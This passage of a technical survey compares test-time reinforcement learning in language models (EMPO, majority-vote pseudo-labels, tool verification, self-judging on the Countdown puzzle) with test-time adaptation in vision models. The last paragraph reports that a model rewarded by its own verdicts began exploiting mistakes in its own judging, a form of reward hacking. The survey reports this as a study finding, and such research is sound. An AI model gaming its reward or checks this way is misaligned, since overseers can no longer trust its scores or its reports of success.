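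*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports a clear exception. Its method, EMPO, rewards solutions that agree in meaning with many of the others. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. Because Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, better formatting may account for some of the 18-point gain.

### Where the comparison with vision fails

Language models normalize each token separately, so they have no batch normalization (BN) statistics to replace and no equivalent of the gain from BN adaptation. Vision transformers are a closer counterpart to them than image models that use batch normalization.

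These experiments also do not measure a distribution shift. Unlike an ImageNet-C image, an AIME problem has no clean version to compare it with, and a gain may come from better use of what the model has already learned rather than from adaptation to anything new. The models are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

Sampling gives a language model evidence that a single forward pass through a classifier lacks. Sixty-four sampled solutions can reach an answer by different routes, and the distribution of their answers is more informative than the most common answer alone. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes majority voting for discarding this information, since a narrow majority and an overwhelming one give the same pseudo-label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise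 uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. The closest equivalent in vision is ZERO's vote over altered copies of an image, but those copies all come from the same pixels.

The largest difference is that a program can sometimes check a language model's answer, but it can't confirm in the same way that a photograph shows a Norwich terrier. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to correct votes that would otherwise reinforce a popular wrong answer with every round.

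He and colleagues tested self-checking on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be verified with simple arithmetic. They had the model, rather than a calculator, judge its own solutions and used its verdict as the reward. Around step 200 the model began to exploit mistakes in its own judging, but the rewards then became more accurate again, and true accuracy kept rising. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from just over 60% to more than 80%, and the two base models they tested did much better with this reward than with entropy. However, the smaller base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the judging prompt.
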